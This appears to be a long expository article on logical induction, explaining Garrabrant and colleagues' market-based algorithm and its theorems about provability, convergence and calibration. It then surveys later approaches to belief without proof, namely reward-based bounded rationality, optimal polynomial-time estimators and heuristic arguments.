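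Making profits by taking ever larger risks does not count as exploitation either. Suppose a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes a profit each time, but its lowest plausible net worth is −$4 in the first round, −$38 in the second and −$378 in the third, and keeps falling without limit as the trades grow. A trader that buys one share each time makes 20 cents per swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk, so it exploits the market if the swings never stop.

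### Two independent sentences at 20 and 30 cents

A market can also lose money on sentences that no proof will settle. Let φ be the sentence "PA does not prove 0 = 1" and ψ the sentence "PA proves 0 = 2". If PA is sound, both are independent of it. PA proves "φ or ψ", because it can prove that a proof of 0 = 1 in PA would yield a proof of 0 = 2.

A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total.

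| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Only φ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither true (until "φ or ψ" enters the process) | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process contains "φ or ψ", the world in the last row is no longer plausible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the prices stay the same and the trader buys again every day, it exploits the market, although the deductive process never confirms either sentence. This is why the definition values shares in all plausible worlds instead of waiting for them to pay out. The prices of independent sentences have to be consistent with each other, even though no proof will ever show which of the sentences are true.

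### A sentence about its own price

Traders can use only continuous formulas, so a small enough change in prices changes the number of shares only slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why continuity matters with a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Gödel's method for constructing G also produces χ, because a program calculates the prices and PA can describe that program.

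Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own market price on a given day is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could use a strategy with a sudden jump, buying one share of χ that day if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader has bought a share worth $1. At 50 cents, χ is false, so the share the trader sells is worthless. The trader makes at least 50 cents at any price, and could exploit every computable market by waiting for each such sentence to be settled and then trading on a new one about a later day's price.

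A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between. It might buy one share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5 cents and none at 50 cents, and sell one share at 51 cents. At 49.99 cents, it buys a hundredth of a share and makes about half a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices.

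*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018), first presented in 2005, had already used continuity in this way to forecast yes-or-no events one at a time. Before each forecast, a bettor announces how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible price. If it would neither buy nor sell at some price, the forecaster chooses that price. Otherwise, continuity implies that the bettor would buy at every price or sell at every price. The forecaster then chooses $1 if the bettor would buy and $0 if it would sell, so the bettor cannot gain.

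Vovk and colleagues also consider an event that occurs exactly when its forecast is below 50%. Their forecasts approach 50%, and an observer who can read them only to limited precision cannot detect anything wrong.

### Finding prices at which one trader cannot gain

When there are many sentences, the number of shares a trader buys of one can depend on the prices of others, so the prices have to be found together. Garrabrant and colleagues use L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that any continuous rule for moving points within a cube, of any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is.

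Here each dimension is the price of one sentence the trader might trade that day. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but it produces the right fixed point. When the rule leaves every price unchanged, then for each sentence the trader is either not trading it, buying it at $1 or selling it at $0, so the trader cannot gain in any world.

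For the trader that compares φ with "not not φ", the rule turns prices of 40 and 55 cents into 55 and 40 cents. Applying it again swaps them back. The fixed points are the pairs of equal prices, but repeatedly applying the rule from these starting prices never reaches one.

The algorithm therefore finds prices by brute force, trying finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Brouwer's theorem and continuity guarantee that such a list exists. The program can check each list because only the truth values of the finitely many sentences being traded matter. Over all days, the trader makes less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it does not exploit the market.

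### Combining all the traders into one

No efficiently computable trader may be able to exploit a logical inductor. No program can identify exactly which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm uses a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. The list contains every efficiently computable trader at least once.

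If the algorithm simply added up the traders' trades, one trader's losses could hide another's gains. When one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined net worth stays at zero, and prices that stop the pair from gaining might not stop the first trader. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $5, and in the worst plausible world the trader has lost $3 so far and would lose another $4 today. It has only $2 left to lose, so the algorithm halves today's trade. If a trader's possible losses never reach its budget, the algorithm leaves its trades unchanged.

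Nobody can calculate in general how large a budget a trader needs, so the algorithm includes a version of every trader for each whole-dollar budget. It combines these versions into one *trading firm*, in which the kth trader joins on day k and its version with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2. If any trader exploited the market, a version of it with a large enough budget would too. That version's contribution to the firm's net worth would grow without limit while the other versions lost at most $2 in total, so the firm would also exploit the market.

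On each day n, the algorithm works out the firm's strategy from past prices, then searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain stays below $1, so neither it nor any efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

The proof also limits what each trader can win, but the limits are enormous. If trader 10's possible losses always stay below $5, it can make at most 3 × 2¹⁵ = $98,304 after it joins. Under the same condition, the limit for trader 1,000 is about $10³⁰³.

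### What the criterion gives up

The Dutch book argument rules out a sure profit even for a bookmaker who knows logical facts that the reasoner does not. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who objected to this in 1990. Yuan calls the new criterion a weak version of the same condition. It is weaker in several ways:

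| | Dutch book argument | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bet | Anyone, however much logic they know | Traders with continuous strategies that a program can write out in polynomial time |
| What they must not be able to do | Make any sure profit, however small | Have unlimited possible gains with limited possible losses |
| What the test applies to | The prices at one moment | The whole endless sequence of prices |
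| Which cases count | Those that are logically possible | Those plausible on the day, including some that are logically impossible |

Suppose the googolth digit of π is 7, and a market prices that claim at 10 cents until a proof arrives. A trader whose program happens to contain the right answer can buy one share a day and will make 90 cents on each. If the price rises to $1 once the proof arrives, the trader's total profit is finite, so the market has not violated the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones leaves it a logical inductor. The criterion therefore never rules out a particular price on a particular day, and a reasoner who needs a probability by Friday has no guarantee that it will be sensible.

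The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the same construction works with linear-time traders, though the market would lack some desirable properties. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows how to use an ordinary logical inductor to protect against strategies whose running time grows faster. The or­iginal market is shortened to the prices and theorems of days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2^(2ⁿ). On those days, a polynomial-time trader has enough time to carry out the nth step of any exponential-time strategy, and it can refrain from trading on the days in between. A polynomial-time trader could therefore exploit the original market if an exponential-time trader could exploit the shortened one.

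### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They give no figure, because the time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. A small example gives some idea of the time needed. Ten sentences priced in whole cents have 101¹⁰ possible price lists and 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. Checking every price list against every combination at a billion checks per second would take about 3.6 million years, and the search needs finer prices as the permitted gain halves each day.

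Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations. No computer can carry out that theory, but many practical methods also combine the advice of several predictors and reward the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether a market with a few simple traders and approximate prices would work well in a limited area of mathematics.

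The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question, so someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it towards sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture. In a discussion below Yuan's article, Corfield objects that the theory therefore explains little about what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen replies that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow a procedure that a computer could run in polynomial time, then some trader uses it, and the prices must become at least as accurate as that procedure's predictions.

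Another limit, which faster hardware would not remove, is that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to price each theorem near $1, if its theory can describe computations. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin ε and a day after the one given on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, the logical induction criterion implies that its price converges to something below $1, so the second succeeds. This procedure would decide which sentences are theorems, which Church's theorem shows is impossible.

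## What a logical inductor concludes about unprovable and unproved sentences

A logical inductor's price for a theorem eventually comes close to $1, but nobody can calculate in general when, so it is important to distinguish a price's limit from its value on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove theorems about both. This section applies those theorems with PA as the theory, assuming that PA is sound and that the deductive process contains on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

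### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, called its *limiting probability* P∞(φ). If some price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at each low and selling it at the next high. Garrabrant and colleagues make this strategy continuous by having the trader buy and sell gradually. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns one full share by the time the price reaches 40, then starts selling above 55 cents and has nothing left at 60.

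The limiting probabilities are also coherent. Theorems have limit 1 and refutable sentences have limit 0, since a trader could exploit any other lasting price by buying theorems, as with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, or selling refutable sentences. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60 cents. A trader can sell a share of φ and a share of ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, the payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader makes 10 cents a day.

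Under the *non-dogmatism* theorem, the limit of φ's price is below 1 if PA does not prove φ, and above 0 if PA does not refute φ. Suppose PA does not refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards 0. A trader buys one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it has spent less than $1 and owns ten shares. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and in that world the shares are worth $10. The trader can never lose more than $1, while its possible gains are unbounded, so it exploits the market. The argument for a price approaching $1 is similar, but uses a trader that sells shares.

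The limit is therefore 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for independent sentences. As with Demski's random theories, anyone who knew the limits would know whether PA proves φ, but the market's program only prints each day's prices.

The trader in the non-dogmatism proof buys shares in φ even if they will never pay out. For example, φ could be "PA contains a contradiction". This sentence is false, so its shares have value only in worlds that contain non-standard numbers. No proof in PA will ever rule those worlds out, so the price must still stay above some positive value from some day on.

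The *Occam bounds* limit how close to 0 or 1 an unsettled sentence can come. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. For some fixed positive number C,

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not prove φ, and

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not refute φ.

The proof uses an infinite list of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ, but only at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ and at most $1 over all sentences. If no C worked, then for every k some sentence that PA does not refute would become cheap enough for trader k to buy all k + 1 shares. In some plausible world, trader k would then be at least k dollars ahead. A suitable combination of these traders would exploit the market. No program can compute κ, but the traders can use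 estimates that approach 2^(−κ(φ)) from below.

The guaranteed gap is tiny. If the shortest program for φ has 1,000 bits, the gap is C times about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the theorem does not give a value for C.

### Theorems that are easy to write down and hard to prove

PA proves each sentence S(N) from Gödel's speedup theorem, but only with proofs of at least N symbols. In the series S(10), S(100), S(1,000) and so on, the nth sentence is S(10ⁿ). A program can write that sentence down quickly, because the numeral for 10ⁿ has only n + 1 digits, but the sentence does not enter the deductive process before day 10ⁿ.

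*Provability induction* is the theorem that, if a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1 as n grows. The market therefore comes to price each new theorem in the sequence near $1 long before the deductive process confirms it.

To see why, suppose that the price of the day's sentence kept falling below 95 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to confirm the sentence, collect a profit of at least 5 cents and buy again. It would never risk more than $1, and its total profit could grow without limit. The trader must act in polynomial time, but checking whether the process has confirmed a sentence may take much longer. So on day n it runs the check for only n steps, and it treats the sentence as open until a check finishes. It may notice a confirmation late, but never misses one.

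Pairing the nth sentence with day n is arbitrary. A program can also write out the series S(10^(n²)) in polynomial time, so the market's day-n price for sentence number n² also approaches $1 as n grows. The price then stays near $1 on all later days, by a further theorem called *persistence of knowledge*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and came to trust the rest before he could verify them.

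For any margin, the theorem guarantees that the price of each sentence in the series is within that margin of $1 on the sentence's own day, with finitely many exceptions. It puts no limit on how late the last exception can come, so it guarantees nothing about the price of S(10¹⁰⁰) on day 100.

### Three sentences day by day

Friedman's six-label sentence about finite trees is a single theorem of PA whose proofs all have at least 2^[1000] symbols, a tower of 1,000 twos. Con(PA) is independent of PA. The table gives an invented price history, consistent with the theorems about logical inductors, for these two sentences and for the series S(10ⁿ). The second column gives the price of a different sentence each day.

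| Day n | S(10ⁿ) | Six-label sentence | Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 30% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 30% | 70% |
| 2^[1000] | Above 99.9% | 30% | 70% |
| In the limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |

By day 10,000, the market assigns 96% probability to a sentence that the deductive process will not confirm before day 10^10,000. It has learned to do this from earlier sentences in the series, which the deductive process has already confirmed.

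The six-label sentence could have any price on any of the days listed. It belongs to a series, since one can state the same claim for one label, two labels, three labels and so on, and PA proves each of these true search statements. Provability induction therefore implies that the price of the k-label sentence on day k converges to $1 as k grows. But convergence allows exceptions, and the six-label sentence may be one of them. Its price need not jump to $1 even on the day its proof arrives, because the theorems guarantee only that the price converges to $1 over time.

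A logical inductor's probability for Con(PA) must converge to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorems don't determine the value. A limit of 70% is no more correct than one of 20%, even though Con(PA) is true.

On day 1 billion, the six-label sentence and Con(PA) both have steady prices, and the six-label sentence, which is a theorem, has the lower price. Someone who saw only these prices could not tell which sentence has a proof.

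### The price of "φ has a proof"

The reasoner could instead look at the price of "φ has a proof in PA". If φ has a proof, this sentence is a true search statement, so PA proves it and its price converges to 1.

Suppose φ has no proof in PA. Then "φ has a proof" is false, so PA does not prove it if PA is sound. PA doesn't refute it either, because a consistent theory never proves that a sentence has no proof in that theory. So "φ has a proof" is independent of PA, and by non-dogmatism its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point about "PA is inconsistent", and the argument here extends it to every unprovable φ.

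Coherence also implies a minimum that is the same for all sentences. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, then every sentence has a proof. "φ has a proof" must therefore be at least as probable in the limit as "PA is inconsistent". If that probability is 2%, then even "0 = 1 has a proof" never settles below 2%. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Status of φ | φ | "φ has a proof" | "φ is independent" |
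|---|---|---|---|
| Provable | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refutable | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Independent | Strictly between 0% and 100% | At least 2%, below 100% | Above 0%, at most 98% |

If φ is refutable, the value is exactly 2%, because PA proves that φ is provable if and only if PA is inconsistent. The last entry is at most 98% because independence implies that PA is consistent.

The market also never fully rules out that a false sentence has a proof. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ" only if it proves φ. So for every unprovable φ, the claim that φ has a proof but is false keeps a positive probability.

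The result is different if the sentence limits the length of the proof. Let f be any computable function and φ a sentence with no proof, and consider "φ has a proof of at most f(n) symbols". This can be refuted in PA by checking every string up to that length. It is easy to write down because it can include a program for f, which doesn't have to be run. Provability induction has a counterpart for refutable sentences, in which the trader sells overpriced shares instead of buying underpriced ones. The price of this sentence on day n therefore converges to 0.

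Garrabrant and colleagues state two theorems of this kind. The first, *belief in finite consistency*, is that the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to $1. If ZFC is consistent, the price of the corresponding sentence about ZFC also converges to $1 in a market over PA. The second, *learning not to anticipate halting*, is that if a program never halts, the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" converges to $0. If φ is unprovable, a program that searches for a proof of φ and halts only when it finds one never halts, so the price of "the search finds a proof of φ within f(n) steps" converges to $0.

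Suppose that a logical inductor's probability for "φ has a proof" settles at 5%, and let f(n) be a tower of n twos. On every sufficiently late day n, the inductor assigns a probability of less than 0.1% to φ having a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Nearly all of the 5% is then on φ having only longer proofs. The same is true for every computable function that grows faster than f. The 5% comes from complete extensions of PA in which the "proof" has a non-standard length, greater than every ordinary whole number, so no search could reach it.

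A low price on the claim that a sentence has a short proof is not evidence that it lacks a long one. As n grows, the day-n price of "S(10ⁿ) has a proof" converges to $1, while the day-n price of "S(10ⁿ) has a proof with fewer than 10ⁿ symbols" converges to $0. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the market puts programs that never halt, and some that halt very late, in the "don't hold your breath" category.

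A much simpler reasoner, which assumes that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, would also satisfy the theorem about finite consistency. But it would be wrong for a long time about theories whose contradictions take long proofs. For example, PA plus the negation of S(10ⁿ) is inconsistent, but deriving a contradiction takes roughly as many symbols as proving S(10ⁿ). By contrast, for any series of inconsistent theories that a program can write out in polynomial time, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" converges to $1.

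The same theorems apply to the Turing machines that had not halted by step 40 million. If the theory is ZFC and ZFC is sound, the price of "this machine halts" converges to $1 for Marxen and Buntrock's machine, to $0 for Skelet #17, and to a value strictly between the two for the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. For every computable f, the price on day n of "the 748-state machine halts within f(n) steps" converges to $0.

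### When the question has a length limit

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove or refute any claim that a given sentence has a proof of at most a given number of symbols. This makes it easier for a logical inductor to assign probabilities to such claims, because several of the theorems about logical inductors cover only sentences that the theory can prove or refute.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result about *pseudorandom* series, in which a fraction p of the sentences are true and no method available to traders picks out a subseries with a different long-run fraction. The price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p dollars. In their example, the nth sentence is that the digit of π in place Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. If nobody can efficiently predict these digits, the price of the nth sentence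 on day n converges to 10 cents. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process settles the sentence.

Suppose that a computer writes out an endless series of conjectures. Thirty percent of them have a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols, where n is the conjecture's position in the series, and no method available to traders can predict which ones. As n grows, the price on day n of the sentence "the nth conjecture has a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols" converges to 30%. A mathematician needs this kind of estimate when deciding whether to search for a proof.

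The prices are also *calibrated* on such series. If the market prices the day's sentence near 80% infinitely often, the share of true sentences among these either settles near 80% or keeps fluctuating and returns to about 80% infinitely often.

Neither theorem applies to "the nth conjecture has a proof", with no limit on the proof's length, if some of the conjectures have no proof. If a trader sold an overpriced share of this sentence for a conjecture with no proof, PA would never refute the sentence. The trader would always be exposed to a loss in some plausible worlds, and repeating the trade would make its possible losses unlimited. So a logical inductor can learn how often proofs of a certain length turn up, but these theorems do not show that it learns how often sentences have no proof at all.

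### One price would be enough

The gap in the Occam bounds leads to a short proof that the limits have no computable rate of convergence. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays within ε of its limit. To decide whether PA proves φ, one could then do the following:

1. Calculate an upper bound on κ(φ) from the text of φ. This is possible because one program that prints φ simply contains it.
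2. Use this bound to calculate a positive number g such that P∞(φ) is at most 1 − g if φ is unprovable. Nobody knows C, but some positive fraction is smaller than C, and a program with that fraction built in would work.
3. Find a day after which the price is within g/2 of its limit, and read the price on the next day.

If PA proves φ, the limit is 1 and the price is above 1 − g/2. If PA does not prove φ, the limit is at most 1 − g and the price is below 1 − g/2. A single price would therefore be enough to decide whether PA proves φ, which contradicts Church's theorem.

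The Occam bounds come from *Logical Induction*, but the three steps are a deduction from them. The earlier proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, which uses two parallel searches, is stronger because it rules out a computable rate even for theorems alone. The argument from the Occam bounds shows more directly that a bounded reasoner can't calculate how long to wait before the price is accurate enough, though it could calculate, up to the unknown constant, how small a difference it needs to detect.

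### Assuming a sentence that may be refutable

Mathematicians often assume an unproved conjecture and work out what would follow. A market can do something similar with conditional prices. The price of χ given φ is the price of "χ and φ" divided by the price of φ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent. For example, if "χ and φ" costs 12 cents and φ costs 1 cent, the quotient is 12.

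Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices given φ form a logical inductor for the theory with φ added as an axiom. If φ is independent, all the theorems about convergence and provability induction therefore apply to these prices too. Given Con(PA), for instance, the prices behave like those of a market over PA plus Con(PA), where the sentences S(N) have short proofs. One reason for wanting non-dogmatism, given in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, is that conditioning on a sentence of probability 0 can cause problems.

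If φ is refutable, its price goes to 0 and the theory with φ added is inconsistent, so being a logical inductor for that theory guarantees nothing. Still, in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curve would not be modular. Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect similarly sensible conditional prices before a proof is found, but they have no theorem showing this. A reasoner who cannot tell whether φ is refutable or independent therefore does not know whether it can rely on the prices conditional on φ.

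### Bad prices for any finite time

A market could price 0 = 1 at $1 and every theorem at $0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, then switch to a logical inductor's prices, and still meet the logical induction criterion. Suppose a trader exploited this market. One could write the bad prices into a copy of the trader's program, so that the copy used them whenever the original looked up an early price. On the logical inductor's market, the copy would make the same trades at the same prices after the switch. The two traders' net worths would differ only by a bounded amount, due to trades made before the switch, so the copy would exploit the logical inductor's market. No trader can do that, so no trader can exploit the market with the bad prices.

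Any finite record of prices is compatible with the criterion, so nobody could observe a violation. This is a serious objection to using the criterion as a standard for bounded reasoners.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* does more than the criterion requires by limiting how much each trader can win, but the limit is too weak to solve the problem. Suppose the trader that buys underpriced sentences S(10ⁿ) is tenth on the algorithm's list, risks less than $1 and makes at least 5 cents each time. The algorithm's weights limit its winnings to 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144, so it can profit at most about 123,000 times.

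This limits the number of profitable trades but not how long they take. If the trader buys S(10¹⁰) on day 10 and waits for it to enter the deductive process, it cannot buy again before day 10¹⁰. If it then buys that day's sentence, it must wait until at least day 10^(10¹⁰). After 123,000 such trades, the day number would be at least a tower of 123,000 tens. Meanwhile the market could underprice every other sentence in the series, and this trader would be unable to buy them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader could exploit low prices on theorems faster. They leave open the tradeoff between running time and speed of convergence. The algorithm's prices may become sensible much earlier than this example suggests, but they have no theorem that guarantees it.

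Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that a good method for reasoning under logical uncertainty should have, many of them proposed by earlier writers, and report that theirs has 12. They concede that some of the 12 are open to dispute, because the method may achieve them only in the long run and with errors that shrink slowly. The method lacks efficiency, the ability to concentrate on a chosen question, and growing certainty in a general statement as the reasoner checks more cases. They are unsure how well it handles false assumptions and old evidence. No computable method could have all 17 properties, because becoming certain by checking cases conflicts with coherence in the limit.

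## Since 2016: Other accounts of belief without proof

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, but its probabilities may be unreasonable for an arbitrarily long but finite time. A mathematician deciding whether to spend another month on a proof could do without these probabilities if there were some other way to learn when searching is worthwhile.

### Learning from rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes a series of decisions. In each round it picks one of finitely many options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it.

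The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendations in some rounds. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of actual rewards from promised rewards in those rounds grows without limit.

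Suppose the agent gets a new conjecture in each round. It can take a sure reward, which varies from round to round, or run a proof search with a time limit, which gives a reward of 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise. Thirty percent of the searches would succeed, and no efficient method predicts which. Under one hypothesis, the agent should always search and can expect an average reward of at least 0.5. After 1,000 tests, the total reward is about 300 instead of at least 500, so the agent can ignore this hypothesis. Under another, the agent should also search but can expect an average of at least 0.29. The searches yield more than that, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.29.

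The same reasoning applies to every promise below 0.3, and to a hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 0.3 and the sure reward. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must search in nearly all rounds where the sure reward is below 0.3 and take the sure reward in nearly all rounds where it is higher. Oesterheld and colleagues give this argument for bets on remote binary digits of π.

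The agent does not need to know why a search for a proof failed. The reward is 0 whether a conjecture has no proof or its proof is too long, and the agent can still learn how often searching earns a reward. It can't learn from a bet on whether an independent sentence is true, because each round has to end with a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

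They build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and can bid up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. It then deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward it actually receives. A hypothesis whose bids keep exceeding the rewards runs out of money. All accounts also receive small allowances, so a hypothesis that has run out can bid again later. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

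This version limits overestimation at every finite time. No balance falls below zero, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the allowances granted so far. These total about 12 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. But a good hypothesis may have to wait a very long time for its turn. The allowances of hypothesis 100 add up to 0.3 only after about 10¹³⁰⁰ rounds. Replacing n by √n in the formula would shorten the wait to about two million rounds, but the limit on overestimation after 1,000 rounds would rise to about 0.1 per round.

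The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, it cannot work within the same time limit as the hypotheses.

### The smallest average error over many questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 24% of such numbers around that size are prime. (It equals 271 × 28,099, so it is not prime.) A calculation of known length settles this bet. Kosoy contrasts it with the claim that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, which mathematicians may never settle, and with the continuum hypothesis, which has no direct test in either direction.

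Kosoy therefore defines good estimates for a whole class of yes-or-no questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator is a program that answers each question with a number, in time polynomial in k. It is *optimal* if no other such program's mean squared error is smaller by more than an amount that vanishes as k grows. If 24% of the answers in a class are "yes", always estimating 0.24 gives a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always estimating 0 and 0.25 for always estimating 0.5.

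A program that can tell the questions apart does better still. A polynomial-time primality test exists, so an optimal estimator for primes gives values close to 0 or 1. An estimate of 24% is reasonable only for someone limited to mental arithmetic. Kosoy also shows that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, there are classes of questions for which always estimating 1/2 is optimal.

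Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Subject to some conditions, they are calibrated, and they add up correctly for answers that exclude each other. Under a suitable definition of "optimal", every class of questions has an optimal estimator if the estimator may use a short string of advice for each question size. This holds even for the question "does PA prove φ?", which no algorithm can decide. But the advice is the best short program for questions of that size, and identifying that program would require knowing which sentences PA proves.

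Kosoy's other existence theorem requires, instead of such advice, a way to generate typical questions together with answers that are right on average. One can then run every short program on these examples and keep the program with the smallest squared error. This works poorly for provability. A computer can produce theorems by writing out random proofs, but it has no general way to produce typical sentences that lack a proof and label them correctly.

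The definition is no help in choosing a value for a single sentence. If the class contains only Goldbach's conjecture, either the program that always prints 0 or the one that always prints 1 has no error, but the definition cannot be used to tell which. If the class is large, an optimal estimator can give the conjecture any value, because one sentence hardly affects the average error.

### Presuming independence

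To judge a conjecture, mathematicians often calculate how many counterexamples they would expect by chance. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule behind such *heuristic arguments*. If we know how likely A and B each are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of both, and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

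One of their examples is Fermat's equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, where we can assume that b is at most a. For a given a, the sum lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. Of the a⁴ whole numbers in that range, a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two kinds of number are unrelated, we should expect about

a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a²

numbers of both kinds. For a = 6 the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, so the expected number is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%. For smaller a there is none. Adding up the expected numbers for all a gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has a solution. Further considerations change the estimate:

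| What we notice | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so a = 6 fails | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by 2, 3 and so on gives nothing new | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near a⁴ than near 2a⁴ | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of further cases brings the chance down to about 0.01%. Fermat himself proved that there is no solution.

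The same method fails for cubes. The expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a, and the sum of these numbers grows without limit, though very slowly. We should expect about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. The method so gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there is none. Even if the method's estimates were right, a search up to a million would find nothing about 5% of the time, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence against the method.

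The estimate is wrong because it ignores a connection between solutions. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues stress that their percentages measure only luck. The percentages leave out the chance that someone will notice a new connection, so even an estimate of 100% can be wrong.

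They consider such large revisions unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution either. A heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

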